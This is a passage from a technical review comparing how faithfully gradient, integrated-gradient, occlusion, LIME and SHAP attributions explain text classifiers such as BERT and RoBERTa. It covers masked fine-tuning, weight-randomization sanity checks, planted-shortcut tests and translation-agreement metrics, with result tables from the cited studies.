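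Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test assumes that the texts are in-distribution and a pass means only that it found no evidence against this. The test also compares activations one at a time before combining the results, so it could miss an unusual combination of individually normal values. But it addresses the mismatch between random masking in training and targeted masking during evaluation, which Hase and his co-authors left unresolved for their Counterfactual-Trained models.

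### Gradient and occlusion methods compared

With such a classifier, the faithfulness test follows Recursive ROAR without the retraining. The tester computes the scores, masks the top 10 per cent of tokens, recomputes the scores for the masked text with the same classifier, masks another 10 per cent, and continues until the whole text is masked. The resulting curve describes the classifier that users would run. Class leakage also largely disappears, because no classifier is trained on texts masked according to an attribution.

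Madsen and colleagues compared nine attributions. Six were the signed and absolute values of gradient-times-input, IG and leave-one-out (their name for masking each token alone). The other three were two unsigned versions of the gradient, which differ in how they measure its length, and the beam search over erasure orders, which optimizes the test score directly. Leave-one-out and beam search are occlusion methods, since they mask tokens and observe the output.

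The table shows RACU for RoBERTa-base on five of the 16 datasets. Beam search was too slow for the long texts in IMDB and bAbI-3.

| Attribution | SST2 | SNLI | IMDB | bAbI-2 | bAbI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40.4 | 62.2 | 47.8 | 96.3 | 97.3 |
| Gradient-times-input, absolute | 23.5 | 44.8 | 24.7 | 92.0 | 101.2 |
| IG, absolute | 45.3 | 62.3 | 35.4 | 98.3 | 100.9 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 54.9 | 73.6 | 39.8 | 96.3 | 97.0 |
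| Gradient-times-input, signed | −12.2 | 9.2 | −6.2 | 65.7 | 96.7 |
| IG, signed | 105.6 | 113.5 | 77.3 | 136.3 | 152.5 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3 | 186.6 | 130.7 | 136.0 | 160.5 |
| Beam search | 187.3 | 205.2 | – | 139.2 | – |

Scores can exceed 100 because masking by signed attribution removes only the evidence for the correct label. In "dull plot but superb acting", masking "superb" and "acting" leaves "dull", so the classifier predicts the wrong class. Over a dataset, this can push accuracy below its level on fully masked text. Signed and unsigned attributions therefore have different maximum scores and are most fairly compared within each group.

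Among the signed attributions, leave-one-out occlusion usually scored highest by a wide margin, and signed IG matched it only on bAbI-2. Beam search was usually best where it was feasible, but on BoolQ leave-one-out scored higher, 323.1 against 261.4. Results for RoBERTa-large followed the same pattern. On SST2, its scores were 133.1 for signed IG, 164.0 for leave-one-out and 184.5 for beam search.

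The paper's conclusion that occlusion methods are consistently the most faithful does not hold for the unsigned attributions. Leave-one-out led on SST2 and SNLI, but the gradient led on IMDB, with overlapping intervals, and clearly on Anemia, with 62.1 against 49.2. On the two bAbI tasks, all the unsigned attributions were close to the ceiling. Much of occlusion's lead therefore depends on the sign, which separates tokens that support the correct label from those that oppose it. Occlusion may also benefit from resembling the test, as LIME may have on ERASER.

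Signed gradient-times-input did worse than random masking on SST2 and IMDB, and Madsen and colleagues call its poor results curious, given how well IG does. RoBERTa's architecture may be part of the reason, though the experiments do not test this. The model adds a position vector to each word's embedding and then normalizes the sum, so multiplying the whole sum by a constant hardly changes the output. The gradient's dot product with that sum is therefore close to zero. Its product with the word's embedding alone is then roughly the negative of its product with the other vectors in the sum (the position vector and a constant vector that RoBERTa adds everywhere), which makes it a poor measure of the word's importance. IG partly avoids the problem because its path starts with the word's embedding at zero, so the embedding's size relative to the position vector changes along the path.

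The new results also differ sharply from those of Recursive ROAR. On IMDB, the gradient's score rose from 25.4 to 47.8, moving above absolute IG, which stayed at about 35. On bAbI-3, absolute IG's score rose from −27.9 to 100.9. The classifiers differ, and the new one was more accurate on bAbI-3, at 90 per cent. But such a large change supports the suspicion that leakage or failed training runs caused the earlier negative score.

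Madsen and colleagues claim that masked fine-tuning makes the attributions themselves more faithful. They do not test this directly, because they consider the metric invalid for a classifier without masked fine-tuning. The comparison with Recursive ROAR changes both the classifier and the test, so it cannot distinguish more faithful attributions from better measurement.

Gradients are still faster to compute. For the 25,000 IMDB test reviews, computing the attributions with RoBERTa-base took 34 minutes for the gradient, almost seven hours for IG and about 25 hours for leave-one-out. The test itself took 13 minutes. The main practical drawback of masked fine-tuning is that developers have to choose it before they deploy a classifier, so they cannot use it to check the attributions of one already in service.

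These experiments cover encoder models, which read the whole text at once and have a mask token from pretraining. Decoder models, which generate text from left to right, usually have no mask token. Madsen and colleagues suggest training a decoder on randomly masked inputs while it continues to predict the next token, or converting it into a masked model for classification. For a model that follows instructions, it may be enough to explain in the prompt that a marker stands for redacted text. They tested none of these ideas, though they note that Vafa and colleagues used similar training in 2021 to find small sets of tokens that explain a decoder's next word.

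## Sanity checks with randomized weights

The tests described so far change the text, the classifier's training or both. A randomization test keeps the text intact and destroys what the classifier has learned. If the attribution stays the same, it did not depend on the learned weights, so it cannot explain what the classifier learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two such tests for image classifiers.

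### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test randomizes the model's weights. The tester computes an attribution with the trained model, replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers, and recomputes the attribution for the same input. Then the tester randomizes the next layer down as well, and continues until no trained layer is left. Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomization. In a variant, they randomize one layer at a time and keep the others trained, which isolates the layers an attribution depends on.

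In the second test, the tester shuffles the training labels and trains a new model of the same architecture until it has memorized more than 95 per cent of them. On new inputs, this model does no better than chance. An attribution that is the same for this model and the one trained on the correct labels cannot reflect the relationship between inputs and correct labels.

The tester can compare two attributions with Spearman's rank correlation, which, like Kendall's, runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. The result depends heavily on whether the tester keeps the signs of the scores. If three tokens have scores of 3, −2 and 1 before randomization and −3, 2 and −1 afterwards, the correlation is −1 for the signed scores and 1 for their absolute values.

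### Results for image models

Adebayo and colleagues tested a large network trained on ImageNet photographs and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing. The plain gradient changed substantially under both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, hardly changed even when all the weights were random.

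A bird was still visible in the gradient-times-input and IG heatmaps after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the correlation of absolute scores stayed high. But the correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Shuffling the labels also changed many signs but left the outline of the digit visible.

The signed comparison addressed a criticism of an earlier workshop paper by the same team, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which had compared absolute values. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that the paper's result for IG on MNIST came from two choices in the analysis. About 80 per cent of the pixels in an MNIST image are black, and with a black reference input, IG gives these pixels a score of exactly zero under any model. Two lists with zeros in the same half of their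 positions and random positive numbers elsewhere already have a rank correlation above 0.8.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation of absolute scores fell to about 0.4. The correlation of signed scores fell to zero even with the black pixels included. They claimed only that the experiment had not shown IG to be untrustworthy. Shared zeros are less of a problem in text, but they can occur if the reference keeps some of the original tokens, such as the start and end markers.

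### The input as a factor in the score

The difference between input and reference explains the remaining correlation of 0.4. IG multiplies this difference by an averaged gradient, and randomizing the weights changes only the gradient. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied MNIST images by random vectors, and the absolute values of two such products had an average correlation of 0.424, close to what they had found for IG.

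The same reasoning applies to token embeddings. Suppose that random weights make the entries of token $i$'s gradient $g_i$ independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then gradient-times-input has

$$\mathbb{E}[g_i \cdot x_i] = 0, \qquad \text{SD}(g_i \cdot x_i) = \sigma \lVert x_i \rVert$$

When the weights are randomized, a token's gradient-times-input score has a random sign, but its typical size is proportional to the length of the token's embedding. Tokens with long embeddings therefore tend to have large absolute scores under any weights. For integrated gradients (IG), the relevant length is the distance between the token's embedding and the reference.

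The strength of this effect depends on how the tester reduces each vector to one number. When the tester sums the entries of the elementwise product of gradient and embedding, and the gradients are independent and normally distributed, a token whose embedding is twice as long as another's has the larger absolute score in about 70 per cent of random draws. If its embedding is only 10 per cent longer, the figure is 53 per cent. With signed scores, it is 50 per cent in both cases. If the tester instead takes the length of the product, positive and negative entries don't cancel, and with several hundred entries the token whose embedding is twice as long will almost always rank higher. These figures are only a guide, because gradients in a real random network are not independent.

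### Cascading randomization in BERT

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) applied the tests to text in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 and then randomized the classification layer, the pooling layer that feeds it, and BERT's twelve encoder layers from the top down. They repeated the randomization ten times at each stage.

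They mainly compared global IG, the usual method, with local IG, which leaves out the final multiplication. For both, they summed the values across each token's embedding, keeping the signs. They compared attributions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of scores in the same proportions and 0 for unrelated lists, and also by rank correlation and Euclidean distance.

The attributions from both versions of IG changed as soon as the classification layer was randomized. The median cosine similarity and rank correlation were close to zero, although the rank correlations varied more than they did for images. Some of this variation may come from the sentences being short, since the rank correlation between two unrelated rankings of seven tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.41. The attributions also looked quite different when Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained the classifier on shuffled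 labels.

They conclude that attributions are more sensitive to random weights in text than in images, because the positive and negative values within each embedding cancel when summed. The cancellation is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. For images, their evidence of stability comes from the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch. When they also used rank correlation for images, it too fell to about zero for both versions of IG. Part of the difference between text and images may therefore come from using different similarity measures.

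Kokhlikyan and colleagues also measured infidelity and max-sensitivity. Lower is better for both. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output predicted from the scores for a perturbation and the actual change. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution when the input changes slightly. The table shows both metrics for global IG on the sentence "it is such a fantastic movie".

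| Randomized layers | Infidelity | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Classification layer | 0.016 | 0.77 |
| Down to the top encoder layer | 0.14 | 1.88 |
| All encoder layers | about $10^{-14}$ | 0.46 |

Infidelity thus improved greatly as randomization removed everything the model had learned. Averaged over ten sentences, max-sensitivity changed little, from 0.33 for the trained model to 0.28 with all but the lowest encoder layer randomized. Kokhlikyan and colleagues read the low values as a sign of more trustworthy explanations and a smoother model. But infidelity is a squared error in the units of the output, so a random model whose output hardly changes will have a low value regardless of what that output depends on. For global IG, the perturbation was the whole step from the text to the reference, so infidelity mostly checks completeness, which concerns only the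 sum of the scores.

The sizes of the infidelity scores are also hard to interpret, because the trained model's infidelity averaged about $10^{-16}$ over the ten sentences but was 0.75 for the single sentence. With so few sentences, the experiment is modest evidence that signed IG passes the randomization test for BERT, and the infidelity scores add little.

### Intact encoders and embedding tables

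Randomizing less of the model gives a different result. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) kept the pretrained encoder and randomized only the classification head, the small network on top of it. They used four BERT-family encoders and four datasets, and scored each token by the length of its gradient or IG vector. For comparison, they trained a second classifier whose head started from different random weights.

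Overlap is the Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens in the top 25 per cent of both attributions divided by the number in the top 25 per cent of either. Two unrelated rankings of a long text would have an overlap of about 14 per cent. The table shows averages over the 16 combinations of encoder and dataset. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

| Attribution | Two trained classifiers | Trained and random head |
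|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| IG | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

Gradient attributions from a trained classifier were as similar to those from a model with an untrained head as to those from another trained classifier. The architecture may explain this. The head receives the average of the encoder's token vectors, so it sends the same gradient vector back to every position. Differences between tokens arise only inside the encoder, which is nearly the same in both models, so the length of a token's gradient may mostly reflect how strongly the encoder responds to that token in general.

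Zafar and colleagues also ran an erasure test on the classifiers with random heads, counting how many top-scoring tokens they had to replace before the predicted class changed. The gradient beat random scores in 15 of the 16 combinations and IG did so in 13. They computed each attribution for the same untrained classifier on which they tested it, and a faithful method should identify the tokens that influence a random function too, so this result is not necessarily the failure they consider it to be. It does show that beating random scores is not evidence that an attribution has found something the classifier learned. Their recommendation to report erasure scores for an untrained model as well is therefore sensible.

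*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) later found the same problem with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations down into features that a person can try to describe. In language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the descriptions got similar scores for trained and randomized models, and both scored well above a chance-level control.

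Neither text experiment shows how much the embedding table matters. Kokhlikyan's sequence of randomized layers ends at the lowest encoder layer, and Zafar and colleagues leave randomized embeddings for future work. If the table stays intact, each token's embedding keeps its length, so absolute scores that include the input as a factor can stay partly stable. This may also affect the plain gradient somewhat in BERT, because normalization before the first encoder layer makes the gradient smaller for long vectors and larger for short ones.

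If the tester also randomizes the embedding table, the new embeddings will all have about the same length, because each consists of several hundred random numbers. The old ranking by length disappears, so even a score that merely copies the embedding's length will pass the test. This complication arises because embeddings are learned weights that also serve as the model's input. Image tests do not have it, since pixel values are not learned. Running the test both with and without randomizing the table would show how much of an attribution's stability comes from the embeddings.

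The replacement function can also make scores stable. *Double Trouble* (2021) re-initialized the last layer of BERT classifiers and compared the scores from deleting a word with those from replacing it with words that BERT generates. The replacement scores changed sign less often, and the average change in their size was about 1.5 times smaller. In a sentence about hot air balloons, BERT can easily guess the missing word "hot", so the text hardly changes and the score stays near zero for every classifier.

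### What a pass or a failure proves

A small example shows the difference between sensitivity to weights and faithfulness. Suppose the embeddings of "superb", "acting" and "but" are the single numbers 3, 2 and 1, and the classifier multiplies their sum by a weight $w$. Training sets $w$ to 1, and randomization changes it to 0.4.

| Scores | With $w = 1$ | With $w = 0.4$ | Randomization test | Erasure test with $w = 1$ |
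|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any order | Another random order | Passes | No better than chance |
| Embedding length | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | Fails | Perfect order |
| Gradient-times-input | 3, 2, 1 | 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 | Fails by rank correlation | Perfect order |

Random scores pass because the scores before and after randomization are unrelated, but they contain no information about the classifier. Embedding lengths fail because they don't depend on $w$, yet they happen to rank the tokens correctly for this classifier. They could also do fairly well on real text if the words that matter tend to have long embeddings. But they would give the same ranking for two classifiers that share an embedding table and rely on different words, so they cannot be faithful to both.

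With both sets of weights, gradient-times-input equals the exact drop from erasing each token. Its ranking stays the same because the randomization did not change which token matters most. The necessary condition is therefore only that an attribution must change if the randomized weights change how the output depends on the tokens. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative.

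The two kinds of test also rank attribution methods differently on real networks. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared attributions on 1,000 ImageNet images. Guided Backpropagation did worse than the gradient, gradient-times-input and IG under randomization, but much better than all three when they replaced the highest-scoring regions with blurred copies. They acknowledge that this occlusion test has faults of its own.

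### Objections to the task, the layer order and the similarity measure

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the outcome depends on the data. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network may respond to the digit for that reason alone, while a trained network responds to it because the digit determines the label. The two heatmaps can then look alike even if the attribution method is faithful to both networks.

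They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the input than an untrained one. In one task, each image combined photographs of objects from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the object from the first group determined the label. With both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation, heatmaps from the trained network highlighted the espresso, while those from an untrained network highlighted both objects, so both methods passed.

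This shows that Guided Backpropagation is sometimes sensitive to the weights, although it may not be on ordinary images. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods. One could build a similar task for text by joining two film reviews and training one classifier to predict the sentiment of the first and another to predict the sentiment of the second. A faithful attribution method should then mark different halves of the same text for the two classifiers. Such a test would also avoid random models, which Binder and colleagues criticize as unlike anything a developer would deploy.

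Binder and colleagues raise two main objections, the first of which concerns the similarity measure. They prove that expected SSIM is lowest when the maps have zero covariance, as with random noise, provided the maps are not negatively related on average. A method can therefore do better on the test by being noisier, and gradients in deep networks are known to resemble noise. Rank correlation has the same weakness, because random scores have an expected correlation of zero with any other scores.

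The second objection concerns the order of randomization. If the lower layers' output doesn't depend on a part of the input, changing the layers above them can't make the model's output depend on it, so a faithful attribution must keep giving that part a low score. Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups of neurons are equally large, but one has activations at least three times as strong as the other's. When the stronger group's total contribution under random weights is positive, the probability that the weaker group's total exceeds it is at most about 10 per cent. This result assumes non-negative activations, so it applies only loosely to BERT.

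Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of an image network with such connections, its outputs remained strongly correlated with the original ones. BERT also has skip connections, so randomizing a single layer may not change its attributions much. Binder and colleagues suggest that randomizing from the bottom up might be more informative, because it would remove the strong activations first. They recommend using the existing test only to check whether randomization affects an attribution at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

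Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomization test) averages over samples to reduce noise. Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure and randomizes all the weights at once, then checks whether the attribution has become more complex. Random scores should fail this version because their complexity stays about the same. Hedström et al. report that both variants make the test more reliable, and they proposed them again in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024).

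Efficient MPRT assumes that a trained model's attributions are simpler than a random model's. This is reasonable for a photograph with one object, but a classifier of long reviews may use small pieces of evidence from many words. A faithful attribution of that classifier could already be complex, with little room to become more so when the weights are randomized.

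## Comparisons of gradient variants on text classifiers

Randomizing a classifier's weights can reveal an attribution that ignores the classifier, but it doesn't show whether the gradient score, gradient-times-input or IG is the most faithful. Several studies have compared these variants on the same classifiers, and they disagree about which is best. Much of the disagreement comes from how each study reduces a token's vector to one number. The L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) and the L2 norm (the vector's length) discard the signs of the entries, while the signed mean and signed sum keep them and rank tokens in the same order as each other.

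### Masking curves for three architectures

Atanasova et al. (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared attributions for a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT. They trained each architecture with five random seeds on e-SNLI, long film reviews and tweets labelled by sentiment. They then replaced the highest-scoring tokens with the mask token, in steps of 10 per cent up to 100, and computed the area under the curve of the classifier's F1 score. A smaller area is better because it means the score fell earlier.

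The table shows the areas for BERT. It lists gradient-times-input twice, once using the length of the elementwise product and once using its signed mean. Occlusion here replaces each token with a zero value.

| Attribution | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 38.01 | 49.05 | 39.29 |
| Gradient, mean | 37.98 | 49.32 | 39.20 |
| Gradient-times-input, L2 norm | 37.05 | 50.22 | 37.04 |
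| Gradient-times-input, signed mean | 56.98 | 64.47 | 55.52 |
| LIME | 48.14 | 59.04 | 42.17 |
| Occlusion | 55.24 | 69.00 | 52.23 |
| Random | 56.05 | 49.26 | 56.45 |

The results for gradient-times-input depend heavily on how each token's values are reduced to a single score. On e-SNLI, the norm gives the best score in the table, while the signed mean does slightly worse than random. The norm also does much better than the mean with the convolutional network (31.55 against 47.06, where lower is better) and the LSTM (37.95 against 49.52). Atanasova and her co-authors suspect that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens.

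The gradient's two rows, by contrast, are almost identical, which would be strange if one of them were a signed mean. Zaman and Belinkov found the same similarity in their own experiments and explain that their gradient method returns absolute values, so its mean works like an L1 norm. The same probably happened here, in which case the study did not test a signed gradient.

On the film reviews, no attribution clearly beats random scores. The gradient's lead of 0.21 is far smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which is about nine points. The reviews average 835 tokens, so masking a tenth of the tokens may leave plenty of evidence for the same label.

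Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient methods are the most faithful, ahead of LIME and occlusion. But the gradient methods that did well are unsigned, while LIME and occlusion produce signed scores, and signed gradient-times-input does as badly as occlusion. The comparison therefore confounds the type of method with the type of score. Occlusion's poor result is also surprising because Madsen and colleagues later found signed occlusion far ahead of the gradient on classifiers with masked fine-tuning. One possible reason is that Atanasova and colleagues represented a missing token by zero when computing occlusion scores but used the mask token in their test. Madsen and colleagues used the mask token for both, on a classifier trained on inputs containing it.

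### Planted shortcuts

An erasure curve cannot show what the correct ranking would have been. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, therefore trained classifiers for which they knew part of the answer. They added artificial marker tokens to the vocabulary and used three rules for how the markers determine the label. Under the single-token rule, marker A means one class and marker B the other. Under the context rule, A and B have these meanings only if a third marker is also in the text. Under the ordered-pair rule, both A and B are present, and the one that comes first determines the label. The procedure is as follows:

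1. Copy randomly chosen texts from a real dataset, insert the markers at random positions and label each copy by the rule. The copies make the dataset 20 per cent larger.
2. For the two-token rules, also insert one marker alone into some ordinary texts and keep their original labels, so that a lone marker is not a reliable clue.
3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another of the same architecture on the original data.
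4. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut.
5. Compute attributions for the classifier trained on mixed data, and count how many of the rule's one or two markers are among the same number of top-scoring tokens. This share is the precision.

Step 4 checks that the classifier uses the shortcut. In every setting, the classifiers trained on mixed data labelled at least 99.7 per cent of the new texts correctly. Those trained on the original data were right exactly half the time, so the classifiers trained on mixed data could only have identified the label from the markers. Their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average, so they had also learned the real task.

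This check is convincing for the single-token rule but incomplete for the context rule, because a classifier that ignored the third marker would also label every text in step 4 correctly. A faithful attribution for that classifier should mark only one token. The lone markers in the training data make such a classifier unlikely, and testing on texts with lone markers could rule it out.

The datasets were SST-2, IMDB and Toxicity, a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The table gives precision for single token, context and ordered pair, in that order, averaged over the three datasets. The IG scores are computed from logits.

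| Attribution | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 / 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.77 / 0.51 / 0.53 |
| Gradient, signed mean | 0.41 / 0.42 / 0.42 | 0.37 / 0.33 / 0.36 |
| Gradient-times-input, signed | 0.43 / 0.45 / 0.43 | 1.00 / 0.60 / 0.87 |
| IG, zero reference | 0.43 / 0.45 / 0.43 | 1.00 / 0.78 / 0.86 |
| IG, mask token (BERT) or unknown-word token (LSTM) | 0.80 / 0.57 / 0.60 | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.76 |
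| IG, padding token | 0.48 / 0.40 / 0.20 | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.77 |
| LIME | 0.99 / 0.75 / 0.75 | 1.00 / 0.78 / 0.77 |

With BERT, the gradient norm found the markers almost every time. Its lowest precision on any dataset was 0.87, for the context rule on the long IMDB reviews, and the L1 norm did equally well. With the LSTM, the same score usually found only one of two markers and could rank the other far down. On Toxicity, finding both markers of the context rule required going 26 places down the ranking on average. IG, gradient-times-input and LIME did better there. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy. They trained only one model per setting, so small differences in the table mean little, but the reversal between BERT and the LSTM is too large to be chance variation in training.

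Switching from logits to probabilities changed the results only for IG. For a single gradient, the switch multiplies every token's score by the same factor, as in the earlier sigmoid example. But IG averages gradients from many points, and the factor differs between points. With the mask token as the reference, IG's average precision on BERT fell from 0.65 with logits to 0.46 with probabilities. Using 1,000 IG steps instead of 100 made little difference in most settings.

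At least one other study got misleading results from the signed mean. Bastings and colleagues report that Pezeshkpour and colleagues, citing Atanasova's study, averaged the entries of the gradient and of IG, and then found single-token shortcuts in SST-2 only 12 to 13 per cent of the time. If Atanasova's successful gradient mean was really a mean of absolute values, Pezeshkpour and colleagues used the mean but omitted the absolute values that made it work.

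### Why signed scores fail on BERT

BERT's architecture offers an explanation for the poor signed scores. Like RoBERTa, it normalizes the sum $h$ of a token's embedding and the vectors added to it, so multiplying $h$ by a constant hardly changes the output. Adding the same number to every entry has no effect either, because normalization subtracts the mean of the entries before dividing by their standard deviation. The vector $(1, 2, 3)$ becomes $(-1.22, 0, 1.22)$. So does $(6, 7, 8)$, which has 5 added to every entry, and so does $(2, 4, 6)$, which is twice as long. The rest of the network receives the same vector in all three cases. The output therefore has no slope in either of these directions:

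$$\sum_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_k} = 0, \qquad \nabla_h f \cdot h \approx 0$$

The second equation is approximate only because BERT adds a tiny constant before dividing.

According to the first equation, the signed mean of the gradient is zero for every token, however much the token matters, so the computed value is only rounding error. Rounding errors tend to be larger where the gradient is larger, so a marker with a very large gradient should rank near the top or the bottom, depending on chance. That would give a precision of just under one half, and the observed values are 0.41 and 0.42. This explanation comes from the architecture and not from an experiment, but it fits these values and would also account for the very low comprehensiveness that Hase and colleagues reported for summed gradients.

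The second equation applies to gradient-times-input when the input vector is the whole sum $h$. It also explains why IG with a zero reference had the same precision as gradient-times-input on all nine BERT datasets. Every point on the straight path from zero to $h$ is a multiple of $h$, so the normalized vector and the output stay constant along it. The gradients on the path differ only in size, so averaging them cannot change the ranking. The output changes only at the very start of the path, and a sum over evenly spaced points misses this change.

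With the mask token as the reference, the direction of the vector changes along the path, and IG gets more useful gradients. As a reference, however, the padding token did worse than zero for two of the three rules.

### Agreement across translations

Zaman and Belinkov supplemented their erasure test with one that doesn't erase any tokens. They argue that a multilingual classifier should treat a sentence and its translation alike, so a faithful attribution should mark corresponding words in both. They fine-tuned multilingual BERT and XLM-R on English sentence pairs, then computed attributions for the same test pairs in English, Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. A separate program aligned the words. If the English "8pm" corresponds to the German "20 Uhr", the test adds the scores of "20" and "Uhr" and compares the total with the score of "8pm". The result is the average rank correlation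 between the English scores and the aligned ones.

| Attribution | L2 norm | Signed mean or signed score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 0.720 | 0.059 |
| Layer activation | 0.697 | 0.555 |
| IG | 0.610 | 0.188 |
| Gradient | 0.566 | – |
| Shapley sampling | – | 0.228 |
| Occlusion | – | 0.148 |
| LIME | – | 0.042 |

Zaman and Belinkov conclude that gradient methods are usually more faithful than methods that perturb the input. As in Atanasova's study, however, the successful gradient methods are unsigned and the perturbation methods are signed. Signed IG ranks between occlusion and Shapley sampling, a relative of SHAP, in their table. The results therefore show a much clearer difference between norms and signed scores than between gradient and perturbation methods.

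The high score of layer activation is a more serious problem for the test, because this method ignores the predicted class. An attribution can evidently agree across translations because it reflects the words' meaning or frequency rather than their effect on the prediction. Agreement also depends on how well the model handles the language. Averaged over all methods, it was 0.41 for Spanish but 0.14 for Thai, and it correlated strongly with the classifier's accuracy in each language.

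The paper also argues that erasure metrics cannot distinguish attribution methods well, because the standard deviation of scores across methods was only 0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.02 for sufficiency, compared with 0.25 for agreement across translations. But agreement is a correlation, while the erasure metrics measure drops in probability, so their units differ. A metric with widely spread scores can also still measure the wrong thing. It would be better to compare how much each metric's ranking of the methods changes between training runs.

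### Mosaics of sentences from different classes

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) avoids erasure by joining texts with different labels into mosaics. For SST-2, each mosaic has four sentences in random order, two from a target class and two from the other class, with separator tokens between them. Only sentences that the classifier labels correctly in isolation are used. The correct attribution is then partly known, assuming that evidence for the target class lies in the target sentences and evidence against it in the others.

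Let $P$ be the sum of the positive scores and $N$ the total size of the negative scores, with each sentence's total divided by its length. The metric is the share of all this attribution that falls in the right place:

$$\text{TextFocus} = \frac{P_{\text{target}} + N_{\text{other}}}{P_{\text{target}} + N_{\text{other}} + P_{\text{other}} + N_{\text{target}}}$$

The published definition keeps the minus signs on negative scores, but the metric works as a share only if one adds their absolute values. A perfect attribution gets 1, and random scores average about 0.5.

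The tests used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with a separate classifier for each dataset. Emotion is a set of tweets, each labelled with one of six emotions. For the longer IMDB reviews, each mosaic had only two texts.

| Attribution | SST-2 | IMDB | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, unknown-word token as reference | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Gradient and gradient-times-input | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

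Mariotti and colleagues judge IG the best method overall when computing time is considered, although LIME did better on IMDB. As a check, they computed IG for a randomly initialized model, and the average score on SST-2 fell from 0.91 to 0.51. They also increased the number of steps until IG's scores added up to within 1 per cent of the difference in output. This would detect the failure of a zero reference on BERT.

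The result for the gradient is not evidence against the usual gradient score. The team reduced each gradient to its signed mean, which should again be close to zero for every token because DistilBERT normalizes its embeddings as BERT does. A norm could not have done well either, because it removes the signs that the metric relies on. For example, in a mosaic that joins "superb acting" and "dull plot", with positive as the target class, the four words might have scores of 3, 1, −2 and −1. All the positive scores are in the target text, so the metric is 1. Without the signs, the scores average 2 in the target text and 1.5 in the other, and the metric falls to $2/3.5$, or 0.57. The paper mentions an L2 version of the gradient among the methods that score near chance.

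TextFocus is also a coarse test, because an attribution gets full credit for marking any word in the right sentence, even one that the classifier ignored. This may be why IG did well with all five special tokens that Mariotti's team tried as references, whereas the choice of reference mattered greatly when Bastings and her co-authors required attributions to mark the exact tokens. A mosaic is an unusual input for a classifier trained on single texts. When Mariotti's team repeated one sentence several times in a mosaic, the ranking of its words stayed nearly the same at each position, but such a mosaic lacks the conflicting evidence found in real ones.

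### Newer encoders and random labels

Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) used their software package *EvalxNLP* to compare attributions for XLM-RoBERTa on film reviews. DeepLIFT had the best faithfulness scores overall, mainly on soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency. IG did best on complexity, which measures how concentrated the scores are on a few tokens, and SHAP agreed best with human highlights. Huang and Chan later showed that an attribution can do better on the soft metrics just because its token scores are higher, so DeepLIFT's lead still needs to be confirmed with a test that keeps the same amount of text for each method.

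In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) compared BERT with ModernBERT, a 2024 encoder that represents token positions differently. They generated 20-token sequences, such as random strings of full stops and commas, assigned labels at random, and fine-tuned each model with ten seeds. Because no position or token carries information about the label, they expected an unbiased attribution to rank every position first about equally often.

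With ModernBERT, the plain gradient selected the first position far too often. IG selected positions more evenly but chose full stops more often than commas. The paper measures these biases by the distance between the observed distribution and a uniform one, and finds that the model with more position bias has less bias towards particular tokens. The newer model was not consistently less biased.

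A faithful attribution can still have a biased distribution. A classifier trained on random labels may depend heavily on the first token, even though that token is useless for predicting labels. Kamp and colleagues accept that the model and the seed contribute to the bias, but argue that attribution methods must contribute too, because different methods give different results for the same model. However, the gradient measures sensitivity and IG measures saliency, so their results can differ without either being wrong. Erasing the first token and measuring the change in output would help to determine whether the bias comes from the model or the attribution method.

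### Sources of the conflicting verdicts

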